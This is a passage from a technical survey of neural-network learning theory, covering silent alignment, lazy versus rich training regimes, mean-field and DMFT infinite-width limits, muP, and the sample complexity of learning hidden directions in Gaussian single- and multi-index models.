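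Whitening matters most, because if the inputs have covariance Σ, the first layer initially turns towards Σβ rather than β. For example, if two inputs have variances 4 and 1 and β weights them equally, the first layer initially turns towards (4, 1), which is 31 degrees away from β. It has to rotate back later, while the loss is falling, so the alignment is no longer silent. Atanasov and colleagues saw this in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. As they moved from whitened data towards the original images, more of the change in the kernel coincided with the fall in the loss, and the final kernel predicted the network's outputs less accurately, though still much better than the initial kernel did.

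### Unequal layers

The mode equation assumes that both layers start with the same strength. Conservation makes it easy to drop this assumption. If a² − b² = λ, then a² + b² = √(λ² + 4s²), and the general equation is

ds/dt = √(λ² + 4s²) (σ − s).

With λ = 0 this is the earlier equation. If |λ| is much larger than s, the equation becomes ds/dt ≈ |λ|(σ − s), and every mode approaches its final value at the same rate. In the example, even λ = 2 removes most of the sequential order, with the two modes reaching half strength at t ≈ 0.24 and t ≈ 0.33. Sequential learning therefore requires balanced layers as well as a small initial output.

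Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the matrix version exactly, without assuming aligned initial weights. Their solution covers two-layer networks in which W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ starts as λ times the identity, and it gives the hidden representation and the tangent kernel throughout training. It still requires whitened inputs and a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. As λ moves away from zero in either direction, a network with equal numbers of inputs and outputs passes continuously from the rich regime to the lazy one. In the lazy limit, the kernel is constant and the layer with large weights stays close to a multiple of the identity, but the layer with small weights still learns features that reflect the structure of the task.

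When the initial weights are exactly balanced (λ = 0), the network ends with a task-specific representation regardless of their overall size. Large random weights behave differently because their imbalance is also large. Two balanced networks that learn the same task also end with the same hidden kernel, even from different random initial weights.

Kunin and colleagues studied how the relative initial sizes of the layers affect training in a linear network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = a(w·x). They found that the network learns features quickly only when a and w start at similar sizes. If the output weight a is much larger than w, w turns quickly towards the target, but the tangent kernel, a²(x·x′) + (w·x)(w·x′), hardly changes because its first term dominates, so training is lazy. If w is much larger than a, the network first fits what it can by adjusting a, and w turns only after a delay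 that grows with the imbalance.

This conclusion fails in ReLU networks. The kernel of a ReLU network also depends on which neurons each input activates, and that changes whenever the vectors w turn. Large output weights make these vectors turn quickly, which speeds up feature learning. Kunin and colleagues repeated the student–teacher experiment of Chizat and colleagues with a small initial output. Students with large output weights aligned strongly with the teacher's directions, while those with large input weights did not align at all. With 100-dimensional inputs, large output weights also gave the lowest test loss. Exact solutions for linear networks can therefore wrongly predict how a change in initialisation affects a ReLU network.

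### Stepwise learning beyond the solvable case

Some unwhitened inputs preserve the order of learning. If M has the same principal directions vₖ as the task, with variance dₖ along each, Saxe and colleagues' equations still separate, and each mode obeys ds/dt = 2s(σ − ds). The mode leaves the plateau at a rate set by σ and settles at σ/d. Since σ is the final coefficient times the variance, a network can learn a minor part of the rule early because the inputs vary a lot in that direction.

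For general inputs, the learning dynamics are only conjectured. *Alternating Gradient Flows* describes training from small weights as two repeating steps. Neurons close to zero first rotate independently to increase the correlation of their output with the remaining error. The first to grow to a substantial size then joins the active neurons, which together minimise the loss before the next round. For diagonal linear networks, in which each weight connects to a single input coordinate, Kunin, Marchetti and their co-authors proved that this process matches gradient flow as the initial weights shrink to zero. For fully connected linear networks, they conjecture that the rank of W₂W₁ rises by one in each round, and their formula for the times and loss levels of these steps agrees well with simulations on unwhitened data. The same method recovers the stepwise learning of a simplified transformer,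 without an activation function or softmax, that performs linear regression on examples in its input. The transformer learns the principal components of the inputs in order of variance.

The order in which modes are learned also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses a simplified form of Muon, an optimiser that roughly equalises the singular values of each update, and finds that it learns all modes at the same rate. In the example with four items, a and b would grow at unit speed in each mode. The weaker mode would reach half strength at t ≈ 0.68 and the stronger one at t ≈ 1.38, the reverse of the order under gradient descent. The preference for strong modes thus comes from gradient descent acting on a product of matrices.

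Evidence from nonlinear networks is more mixed. Saxe and colleagues trained a tanh network on their 32-item task, and its modes followed nearly the same curves as in the linear network. They expect such agreement to depend on the problem. Small weights also make it more likely, because tanh is almost linear near zero. ReLU has a kink at zero, so small weights do not make a ReLU network linear. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) nevertheless reports stepwise learning in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to transform random noise into samples resembling its data. The network learned the clusters in the data one by one, and the rank of its first weight matrix rose with each one, but it learned faster than the linear theory predicts.

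The closest nonlinear counterpart to the exact solutions covers only the first plateau. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) studied networks of any depth with one output and a smooth activation such as tanh. Such activations break the conservation law, but so slightly near zero that the layers stay approximately balanced until the network leaves the saddle. If the first r layers start at scale ε and the others at scale one, the plateau lasts for a time proportional to log(1/ε) when r = 2 and to 1/ε^(r−2) when r is three or more. The same laws hold for linear networks, with the total depth in place of r.

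By the theorem, even when the target contains several nonlinear features, their contributions grow together along a single input direction during the first escape, in proportions that the target and the input covariance determine. The theorem therefore does not extend the mode-by-mode order to these networks. Growth along a single direction agrees with the linear theory, since with one output, C is a single row and has only one mode. Any separation between the features must come later, when the activations are no longer nearly linear.

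The plateau's duration is also inversely proportional to Γ, the length of the average of yx, and the proof requires Γ to be positive. Γ is zero for a parity of two or more uniform random bits, so the theorem gives no escape time in that case.

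## Very wide networks and their limiting equations

Removing the activation functions makes training solvable, but a linear network can learn only linear maps. Another simplification keeps the activation functions and lets the number of neurons in each hidden layer, n, grow to infinity. Averages over the neurons then become predictable, even though individual neurons remain random. Whether features change in this limit depends on how the output scales with n.

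### Counting powers of width

A two-layer network with n hidden neurons computes f(x) = s Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x), where σ is the activation function and s is a factor that shrinks as n grows. If aⱼ and wⱼ·x are of order 1 at initialisation, with random signs, and the error is also of order 1, gradient descent with learning rate η changes each aⱼ and each wⱼ·x at a rate of order ηs. A change in one neuron changes the output by s times as much. The effects of all n neurons add up because gradient descent moves every neuron to reduce the same error, so the output changes at a rate of order ηs²n. To keep this rate independent of the width, η must be of order 1/(s²n). Each neuron then changes by an amount of order ηs = 1/(sn).

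| Order of magnitude | Output scale n^(−1/2) | Output scale n^(−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at initialisation | 1 | n^(−1/2) |
| Learning rate | 1 | n |
| Change in each neuron's activation | n^(−1/2) | 1 |

With 10,000 neurons, each activation changes by about 1% under the first scaling and about 100% under the second, ignoring constants. As the width goes to infinity, the network with the first scaling becomes lazy.

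Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, do the same calculation for networks of any depth. They write the output scale as 1/(γ√n) and find that the features change in proportion to γ/√n. Setting γ = γ₀√n, with γ₀ fixed, is therefore the only choice that gives feature learning in the infinite-width limit. A larger γ₀ gives stronger feature learning, and letting γ₀ go to zero recovers the fixed kernel.

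### A moving distribution of neurons

When s = 1/n, the output is an average over the neurons, so it depends only on the distribution of their weights θ = (a, w). Simon and colleagues trace this scaling to work by Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, who treated neurons as interacting particles, and to two other works whose theorems appear below.

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, derived an equation for the distribution of neurons, ρ. Let

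Ψ(θ; ρ) = −E[(y − f(x; ρ)) aσ(w·x)],

which is low for neurons whose output correlates with the network's current error. Each neuron moves downhill on Ψ, so the distribution follows

∂ρ/∂t = 2∇·(ρ∇Ψ),

up to the choice of time scale. This is a conservation law: neurons move, but they never appear or disappear. They influence one another only through the error that they share.

Mei and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent follows this equation if it uses each example only once. With n neurons, D weights per neuron, training time T and small enough steps, the two differ by at most about e^(CT)√(D/n), up to logarithmic terms. The theorem assumes a bounded activation, which excludes ReLU, and the exponential factor makes the bound weak for long training. If C were 1 and T were 10, the width would have to be about 500 million times D before the bound fell to 1. *Mean-Field Analysis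 for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with Gaussian Input* (2024) credits *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) with removing the dependence on dimension. The 2019 paper also includes an output multiplier α, as in lazy training, so the same equation contains the kernel limit.

Simulations agree with the limit at much smaller widths than the bound requires. In one test, Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons to distinguish two classes of 40-dimensional Gaussian inputs, both centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 0.2. Rotation doesn't change the problem, so they only needed to track the lengths of the weight vectors. Histograms of these lengths closely matched a numerical solution of the limiting equation throughout training.

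### Convergence to low loss

The loss is convex in ρ, though not in the weights. Convexity rules out bad local minima among distributions, but it does not guarantee that training reaches a global minimum. Training moves each neuron continuously through weight space, so if neurons occupy two separate regions, the fraction in each stays fixed until some cross the gap.

Noise removes this obstacle. Mei and colleagues added Gaussian noise and weight decay to each step and proved that the distribution converges to a unique equilibrium, where the loss is close to optimal if the noise is small. The convergence time does not depend on the width, but the proof suggests that it can grow exponentially with D. The theorem also requires a width exponential in that time, so the sufficient width is doubly exponential in D in the worst case.

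Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that without noise, if the initial distribution covers every direction and the limiting flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. If the distribution is not optimal, Ψ is negative for some weights θ. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, doubling both a and w quadruples its output, and therefore Ψ. Neurons pointing in the direction of such a θ thus keep growing, which lowers the loss. Training preserves enough of the initial coverage for such neurons to exist. The theorem does not establish that the flow converges, and gives no training time or sufficient width.

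The limiting equation can also predict when training fails. Mei and colleagues trained a network on the Gaussian classification task using an activation that first falls and then rises. Training ended at either a low or a high loss, depending on the scale of the initial weights, and the equation predicted both outcomes. Reaching a low loss therefore depends on the activation and the initialisation even in the infinite-width limit.

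### More than one hidden layer

Scaling sums by 1/n in every layer does not work for deep networks. At initialisation, a sum of n terms with random signs has size of order √n, so dividing by n shrinks the signal by a factor of √n at each hidden layer. Dividing by √n keeps it at order 1. Yang and Hu's maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is equivalent to using 1/√n in the hidden layers, 1/n at the output and a learning rate proportional to n.

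Under this scaling, a typical weight between two hidden layers changes by about n^(−1/2) of its initial size, yet the activations change by order 1. The initial weights contribute n terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. The update to the weight matrix is built from the incoming activations, so its n terms have a consistent sign and add up. Small changes in individual weights therefore do not imply that a deep network is lazy.

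Yang and Hu obtained their limit with Tensor Programs, a framework for tracking the random vectors in a wide network through a sequence of matrix multiplications and nonlinearities. They proved that, for a fixed number of training steps, the neurons in each layer behave as independent draws from a common distribution, and they described exactly how that distribution evolves. Computing this limit takes time exponential in the number of steps, but the limit still has a practical use. As Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) note in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, a learning rate tuned on a narrow network under μP also works for a wider one.

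### Dynamical mean-field theory

Bordelon and Pehlevan describe the same limit with dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), a method from statistical physics. DMFT replaces the weights with a small set of averages. For each layer, the forward kernel Φ is the product of a neuron's activations on two inputs at two training times, averaged over neurons. The backward kernel G is the same average with activations replaced by gradients of the network's output with respect to each neuron's input. The tangent kernel is the sum over layers of Φ from one layer times G from the next, so Φ and G determine how the predictions change.

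To find Φ and G, one follows a single typical neuron. Its total input h has a part that comes from the initial weights and a part that comes from training:

h(x, t) = u(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σᵢ [A(x, t; xᵢ, s) + Δᵢ(s)Φ(x, t; xᵢ, s)] g(xᵢ, s) ds.

Here u is Gaussian noise whose covariance is the forward kernel of the layer below, Δᵢ is the error on training example i, and g is the neuron's gradient. The kernels Φ and A inside the integral also come from the layer below. An analogous equation describes the backward signal, using G from the layer above and a second function B.

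The response functions A and B are necessary because backpropagation uses each weight matrix in the forward pass and its transpose in the backward pass. After the first update, the activations depend on gradients that passed through the initial weights, so those weights can no longer be treated as random numbers independent of the activations. A measures how much activations at time t would change, on average, if the backward signal were disturbed at an earlier time s. B likewise measures how much gradients would change if the forward signal were disturbed. Both are zero in a network with one hidden layer because the inputs are fixed.

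The equations are circular: the kernels determine how the neurons behave, and averages over the neurons determine the kernels. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve them by iteration:

1. Guess the kernels and response functions, and compute the training errors that follow from them.
2. Draw many samples of the Gaussian noise for each layer and solve the equations for h and the backward signal for each sample.
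3. Average over the samples to get new kernels and response functions, mix these with the old ones, and repeat until they stop changing.

A network with three hidden layers needed about 15 rounds.

The derivation averages over all possible initial weights, which gives an integral of a function of the form e^(nS). As n grows, the integral concentrates where S is stationary, and that condition yields the equations above. Physicists use this step routinely, but Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that it is not fully rigorous here. It also assumes that the number of examples and the training time stay fixed as the width grows. The equations have more support than this derivation alone provides, because at γ₀ = 1 their discrete-time version coincides with the process from Tensor Programs.

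*The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of First Order Methods with Random Data* (Celentano, Cheng and Montanari, 2021) proves that gradient flow follows DMFT-type equations over any fixed time in a different limit, where the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion while the number of neurons stays fixed. The averaging in the theorem comes from inputs with independent random entries, so the result applies to thresholds for finding hidden directions but not to infinitely wide layers trained on arbitrary data.

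Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the equations for wide layers by simulation. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the predicted kernels of a network with three hidden layers became nearly identical to the measured ones at a width of about 500. In a linear network with five hidden layers, setting the response functions A and B to zero underestimated how much the kernels changed, so these functions are not negligible. Larger tests are difficult because the computation time grows with the cube of the product of the number of examples and the number of training steps.

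### How the kernel aligns with the labels

In a two-layer network, the mechanism is the same one that causes silent alignment. Early in training, the errors are close to the labels. If the training inputs are perpendicular and of equal length, h therefore changes on each example in proportion to that example's label, and the kernel grows towards yyᵀ.

For a linear two-layer network the DMFT equations have a closed solution. If the kernel starts as the identity matrix **I**, it ends as

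**I** + (√(1 + γ₀²|y|²) − 1) yyᵀ/|y|².

For the four points from the first section, labeled (1, 1, −1, −1), the alignment score stays at 0.5 when γ₀ = 0, but rises to 0.79 when γ₀ = 1 and to 0.99 when γ₀ = 5. For nonlinear networks, the equations give the kernel numerically but not as a simple formula.

In *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*, Imani, Hu and White measured label alignment in ordinary finite networks, meaning how much of the label vector lay along the eigenvectors of the last hidden layer's kernel with large eigenvalues. Alignment increased during training on images and on a medical regression task, across different depths, widths, activations, optimisers and batch sizes, and on both training and test data. This matters for optimisation because a linear model trained on the representation reduces its error fastest along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

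The same measurements show that alignment does not always indicate useful features. When Imani and colleagues shuffled the labels of handwritten digits, a network with three hidden layers still aligned its representation with the meaningless labels. Alignment with one task can also hurt performance on another. When they trained networks on a function of three variables, alignment increased with a function of the same variables in another order but fell below its initial level with a function of three different variables. A linear model trained on the representation performed worse on the function of different variables.

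### Sampling from a posterior

Bayesian theories do not follow training step by step. They assume that it ends in a random sample from a probability distribution over functions:

π(f) ∝ p₀(f) exp(−Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²/(2κ)).

The prior p₀ is the distribution of functions computed by networks with Gaussian random weights, and κ sets the tolerance for errors. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) explain in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* that this description is exact for gradient descent with weight decay and Gaussian noise, run until it reaches equilibrium. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent it is an approximation. Assuming equilibrium discards the initialisation and the order in which features appear. Training must also run long enough to reach equilibrium, which takes exponentially long in the worst case of Mei and colleagues' theorem.

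With the standard scaling and a fixed data set, infinite width turns the prior into a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, and the network learns no features. Bayesian theories recover feature learning by changing the scaling or by letting the data set grow with the width. Li and Sompolinsky did the latter for deep linear networks. They integrated out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and found that each step rescales the kernel. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes later extensions to nonlinear and convolutional networks, in which a few numbers determine the rescaled kernels. Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel instead treated the inputs to each layer's neurons as approximately Gaussian, with a covariance that adapts to the labels. These are physics calculations, and their accuracy for nonlinear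 networks depends on approximations such as near-Gaussianity.

Rubin and colleagues separate the rigorous part of their argument, a lower bound on the number of examples needed, from the rest. They start from the probability q that a network drawn from the prior matches the target well. By Jensen's inequality, the probability under the posterior is at most e^(Pk/(2κ)) times q, where P is the number of examples and k is the average squared error of a network drawn from the prior. Good performance therefore requires at least about 2κ ln(1/q)/k examples. If q = e^(−1000) and κ = k = 1, that is about 2,000 examples. As κ approaches zero, the bound also approaches zero and becomes uninformative.

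The probability q is usually too hard to compute, so the method estimates it by comparing patterns of feature learning. Each layer can keep the fixed Gaussian kernel, amplify one feature within it, or have a few neurons specialise in one feature. The pattern with the lowest cost predicts how the required number of examples scales and where in the network the feature appears. The method reproduces known scaling laws for two-layer networks and extends to three-layer networks and attention. However, the estimate can exceed the true lower bound, so the prediction is not guaranteed.

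Zhang and colleagues object more broadly that theories based on a particular limit or adaptive kernel build in an assumption about how features can evolve, so they don't fully explain why training favours some features over others. They attribute part of this preference to noise, which makes training more likely to find functions that many weight settings can produce. This effect disappears under noiseless gradient flow, so it cannot explain the alignment in Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations.

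### Infinite depth

Depth can go to infinity as well if each layer makes a sufficiently small change. Yao and colleagues study a residual network, in which every layer adds to the representation instead of replacing it:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (1/√(Ln)) W_ℓσ(h_(ℓ−1)), for ℓ = 1, …, L.

The factor 1/√L works for the same reason as 1/√n. The initial random contributions partly cancel, so L terms of size 1/√L sum to order 1. The gradient updates contribute terms of size 1/L, which don't cancel and so also sum to order 1. In the limit, the representation drifts and fluctuates randomly with depth, and both the drift and the fluctuations depend on what the network has learned.

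The main difficulty is again that backpropagation reuses the forward weights. Yao and colleagues proved that after one training step this creates a correlation that persists at infinite width. Its contribution is of order 1/L² per layer, or 1/L in total, so it vanishes as the depth L grows. The limiting equations can then use independent randomness for the forward and backward passes, so they do not need response functions.

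Their theorem takes the width to infinity first and then the depth L, for a fixed number of training steps, each on one example. The Wasserstein distance between the finite-depth and limiting distributions of activations is at most of order 1/√L. This distance measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The proof assumes that the limiting equations have a solution and that representations from different training steps do not become redundant. It covers only residual blocks that each have a single weight matrix, so it does not apply to transformers.

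In experiments on CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues compared normal training with a version whose backward pass started from an independent copy of the initial weights. With the 1/√L factor and a width of 128, the two loss curves nearly coincided even at moderate depth, but without the factor they remained apart.

### Do finite networks approximate infinite ones?

Simon and colleagues use the name Discretization Hypothesis for the idea that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. They compare width and depth to the grid on which a computer solves a differential equation, where a finer grid reduces the error. On this view, finite size generally reduces computation but worsens performance. The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that no other method could provide.

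Networks of different widths should therefore train alike if γ₀ is the same. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels on two classes of CIFAR-10, and the loss and the alignment of the last layer's kernel followed nearly the same curves at both widths. In a deeper version, the loss still agreed, but the kernels of later layers differed more between widths. Yao and colleagues trained for 30 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, which goes beyond the fixed number of steps in their theorem, and measured errors that shrank roughly as 1/L + 1/n.

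These results support the hypothesis for small image tasks, but they do not show which infinite network a large model approximates. Dividing each residual layer's contribution by L instead of √L gives a limit in which the representation changes smoothly with depth. Simon and colleagues report that the two limits give qualitatively different solutions in transformers, and that it is not yet clear which matters more.

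The amount of data raises a similar problem. An infinitely wide network can fit any fixed data set perfectly, but developers of large models usually increase the data along with the number of weights. A limit that keeps the data set fixed cannot reproduce how loss falls with model size when both grow. Simon and colleagues think it will probably be replaced by joint limits, in which data and model size grow together. The result can then depend on the ratio between them.

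## Theorems on finding hidden directions in Gaussian data

Theorems about joint limits need a data model that keeps its meaning as the input dimension d grows. The most widely studied one puts no structure into the inputs and hides all of it in the labels. Each input x has d independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. In a single-index model, the label depends on x through one projection,

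y = g(θ·x) + noise,

where θ is an unknown unit vector and the link function g turns one number into another. In a multi-index model, the label depends on r projections θ₁·x, …, θᵣ·x, and r stays fixed as d grows. A teacher network with three hidden neurons, for example, gives a multi-index model with r = 3.

This input distribution is the same in every direction, so unlabelled inputs contain no information about θ. A network whose weights line up with θ must have used the labels, and researchers in this area formally define feature learning as recovering the hidden directions. Before training, the correlation between a neuron's weight vector w and θ, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, is about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. Training achieves weak recovery if it raises this correlation to a level that does not shrink to zero as d grows.

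With several hidden directions, only the subspace they span is identifiable, because rotating the directions within it and adjusting the link function produces the same data. In *Spectral Phase Transitions in Gaussian Multi-Index Models*, Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026) therefore measure the share of an estimate's squared length that lies in the subspace. An estimate can score above zero by finding only some of the directions.

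Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) proved in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* that, with unlimited computing time, exhaustive search can find θ from a number of examples proportional to d. Gradient descent may need many more examples.

### What one large step achieves

A method with a fixed kernel needs about dᵖ examples to learn a polynomial of degree p in d dimensions, even if the polynomial depends on a single direction. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network needs only about d²r + drᵖ examples when the polynomial depends on r directions. For d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 4, that is two million examples instead of a trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

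The procedure is a modified form of gradient descent. It first subtracts the constant and linear parts from the labels, then takes one large step on the input weights. Weight decay in this step exactly cancels the initial weights, so each neuron's new weight vector is a multiple of its gradient. Finally, the procedure redraws the biases at random and trains only the output weights.

All the feature learning happens in that one step. For Gaussian inputs, integration by parts shows that the average gradient of a neuron with weights w is roughly proportional to Hw, where H is the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the inputs. The target varies only along directions in the hidden subspace, so Hw lies in that subspace. If H has rank r, the vectors Hw of different neurons span the whole subspace.

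The same picture explains the factor d². A random unit vector w has about 1/√d of its length in the hidden subspace, so Hw has length of order 1/√d. Averaging over n examples leaves a random error of length about √(d/n), which is smaller than the length of Hw only if n is well above d². Once the network has found the subspace, it can learn another polynomial in the same directions by retraining its output weights, which takes about rᵖ examples regardless of d.

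Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, studied a first step with far fewer examples, letting n, d and the width N grow in proportion. In that regime, a broad class of fixed kernels can learn only the linear part of the target. Ba and colleagues proved that the first update to the input weights is nearly a rank-one matrix, and that its direction correlates with the linear part of the target. The outcome depends on the learning rate:

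- With a learning rate that does not grow with N, the leading singular vector of the weight matrix aligns with θ, provided that the step exceeds a threshold. Regression on the new features then beats regression on the initial ones, but it still cannot beat the best linear model of the inputs.
- With a learning rate proportional to √N, each neuron's activation changes by an amount of order 1. For some pairs of activation and link function, regression on the new features then beats every kernel in the class.

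The simplest example uses the error function erf, an S-shaped curve, as both activation and link. After the large step, a neuron computes roughly erf(κξ₁ + ξ₂), where ξ₁ = θ·x, ξ₂ is an independent Gaussian variable from the random initial weights, and κ depends on the neuron's output weight. Averaging over many neurons with the same κ removes ξ₂ and gives erf(κξ₁/√3), which equals the target when κ = √3. Because the output weights are random, some neurons have κ close to √3, and regression can select them. The error then falls in proportion to d/n. For tanh, the theorem guarantees that the error is lower than the kernels' but not that it vanishes.

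The analysis by Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi requires the matrix H to be nonzero, and the one by Ba and colleagues requires the target to have a nonzero linear part. Both are zero for the link z³ − 3z, where z = θ·x, because its second derivative, 6z, averages to zero, and so does the link multiplied by z.

### The search phase

In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) analysed many steps of online stochastic gradient descent (online SGD), which uses one new example at each step and then discards it. The time needed to find the hidden direction depends on the information exponent k, which is the lowest degree, starting from 1, at which a Hermite polynomial correlates with the label. The Hermite polynomials are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, and they are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian.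 The exponent is 1 for a ReLU link, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z.

Let m = w·θ be the correlation between the neuron and the hidden direction. If the neuron's activation matches the link, the average loss near m = 0 decreases by an amount of order mᵏ, so the gradient towards θ is of order m^(k−1). At the start m is about 1/√d, so this gradient is close to zero for large k.

A rough calculation gives the required number of examples n for k ≥ 3. With steps of size s, the equation dm/dt = m^(k−1) implies that m grows from 1/√d to a constant once sn reaches about d^((k−2)/2). The random errors of n steps add up to about s√n, which must stay below the initial correlation of 1/√d. The largest step size that satisfies this condition is s = 1/√(nd), and substituting it into sn ≈ d^((k−2)/2) gives n ≈ d^(k−1).

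Ben Arous and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds, up to logarithms:

| Information exponent | Online SGD fails well below | Online SGD succeeds well above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | d |
| 2 | d log d | d (log d)² |
| k ≥ 3 | d^(k−1) | d^(k−1) (log d)² |

The theorems assume that the average loss depends only on m and decreases as m rises from 0 to 1. The lower bound for k ≥ 3 holds for step sizes up to the one used in the calculation above. After weak recovery, the neuron needs only about d more examples to align almost perfectly with θ. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, weak recovery takes on the order of a million examples and the final descent on the order of a thousand. The loss therefore stays on a long plateau and then falls quickly, as it does in linear networks with small weights, but here the plateau comes from the dimension of the input space.

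### Staircases

When the label depends on several directions, finding one can make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz formalised this for inputs made of random bits, each +1 or −1. Consider the target

y = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃,

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are three unknown coordinates of x. At first only z₁ correlates with the label, so neurons start to respond to it. The product z₁z₂ also correlates with the label, so a neuron that already responds to z₁ receives a gradient towards z₂. Once it responds to both, it receives one towards z₃.

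The leap of a target is the largest number of new variables that any one term introduces, when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The target above has leap 1, a condition that Abbe and his co-authors call the merged-staircase property. The product z₁z₂z₃ alone, which is a parity, has leap 3 because it has no simpler term from which a learner could find some of the variables first. The target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ has leap 2.

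Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi describe the staircase property as the condition for learning in the mean-field regime with a number of examples linear in d. For Gaussian inputs, the leap counts Hermite degrees instead of variables, and for a single-index model it equals the information exponent. Abbe and co-authors conjectured that online SGD needs about d^(L−1) examples for a target with leap L ≥ 2, and proved a version of this for a restricted class of Gaussian targets.

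### A bound for one kind of algorithm

The information exponent and the leap both concern correlations with the label itself. As with parities, gradient descent on the squared loss appears to use only such correlations. Correlational statistical-query algorithms, which can query only these correlations, need about d^(k/2) examples or exponentially many queries to learn a single-index model with information exponent k.

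Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi proved a bound of this kind for polynomials of degree p. The theorem limits the error that an algorithm can tolerate in its queries. They list it among their results as a lower bound of d^(p/2) examples for "any gradient descent based learner", but converting the error limit into a number of examples requires treating an adversary's errors like random sampling errors, which they call a heuristic argument.

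The link z³ − 3z shows that the broad reading was wrong. For Gaussian z, the averages of z², z⁴, z⁶, z⁸ and z¹⁰ are 1, 3, 15, 105 and 945. The label has no linear correlation with z, since the average of yz is 3 − 3 = 0. But cubing the label gives

average of y³z = 945 − 9 × 105 + 27 × 15 − 27 × 3 = 324.

Because y³ takes some very large values, this corresponds to a correlation coefficient of only about 0.1, but the coefficient does not shrink as d grows. The transformed label has information exponent 1.

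Inputs with large labels can be used to estimate θ. The label y exceeds 2 exactly when z does, because y − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)². About 2.3% of examples satisfy this, and their inputs have an average projection of 2.37 on θ. Averaging the inputs with y > 2 therefore gives a vector that points partly along θ. With eight examples per dimension, its correlation with θ is about 0.7. In the average of yx over all examples, the many inputs with smaller labels cancel this signal exactly.

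### Reusing examples

Gradient descent can transform the labels itself if it uses an example twice. Suppose that w takes a step of size η on an example, and the gradient is yσ′(w·x)x, where σ is the activation. The new weights w′ satisfy

w′·x ≈ w·x + ηd yσ′(w·x),

because |x|² is about d. The next gradient on the same example is yσ′(w′·x)x. Expanding it in powers of ηd gives

[yσ′ + ηd y²σ′σ″ + ½(ηd)² y³(σ′)²σ‴ + …] x,

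with all derivatives taken at w·x. The second gradient contains y² and y³, so it is no longer a correlational query. The reduction from gradient descent to such queries assumed that the weights do not depend on the example to which the gradient applies.

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues account for every such transformation with the generative exponent k*, the smallest information exponent that any function of the label can have. Equivalently, k* is the lowest degree at which the average of the Hermite polynomial of z, given y, is not always zero. It is never larger than the information exponent. The generative exponent is 1 for z³ − 3z and 2 for z², where z and −z give the same label. If y = zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise, the label averages zero for every z, so the information exponent is infinite. The generative exponent is 2, because the squared label has information exponent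 2.

They proved that general statistical-query algorithms, which can use averages of any function of x and y, need about d^(k*/2) examples when k* is above 2, and gave an efficient algorithm that matches this number. Exhaustive search needs only on the order of d examples, and this gap is evidence, though not proof, that the problem is computationally hard. Algorithms outside the statistical-query class can do better in special cases without noise, as Gaussian elimination does for parities. Smooth link functions exist for every value of k*, but values above 2 require an exact cancellation that typical functions lack.

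Reusing examples can fail to help when the learning rate is small. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) points out that gradient flow on a fixed data set reuses every example continually, yet the best known guarantees for it still depend on the information exponent. The paper proves that when SGD takes two steps on each example, the required number of examples falls from about d^(k−1) to about d^(k*−1), or d if that is larger, as the learning rate of the first step increases.

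The expansion above shows the value of η at which the change occurs for z³ − 3z. The original label pulls w towards θ with a strength of order m², which is 1/d at initialisation. The y³ term adds a pull of order (ηd)². The added pull dominates if η is well above d^(−3/2), and is negligible if η is well below it. The table compares the resulting numbers of examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

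| Method for y = z³ − 3z | Examples | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | d³ | 1 billion |
| Online SGD, or two steps per example with small η | d² | 1 million |
| Best correlational algorithm | d^(3/2) | 32,000 |
| Two steps per example with η of order 1/d | d | 1,000 |

Like reuse, updating the layers in turn can produce powers of the label. Tsiolis and colleagues also analysed an algorithm that updates the output weight and then the input weights, each with its own learning rate. Substituting the updated output weight into the gradient for the input weights produces a y² term, even though the algorithm uses the squared loss. If the square of the link has information exponent 1 or 2, as it does for z³ − 3z, a large enough learning rate for the output weight reduces the number of examples needed to nearly linear in d.

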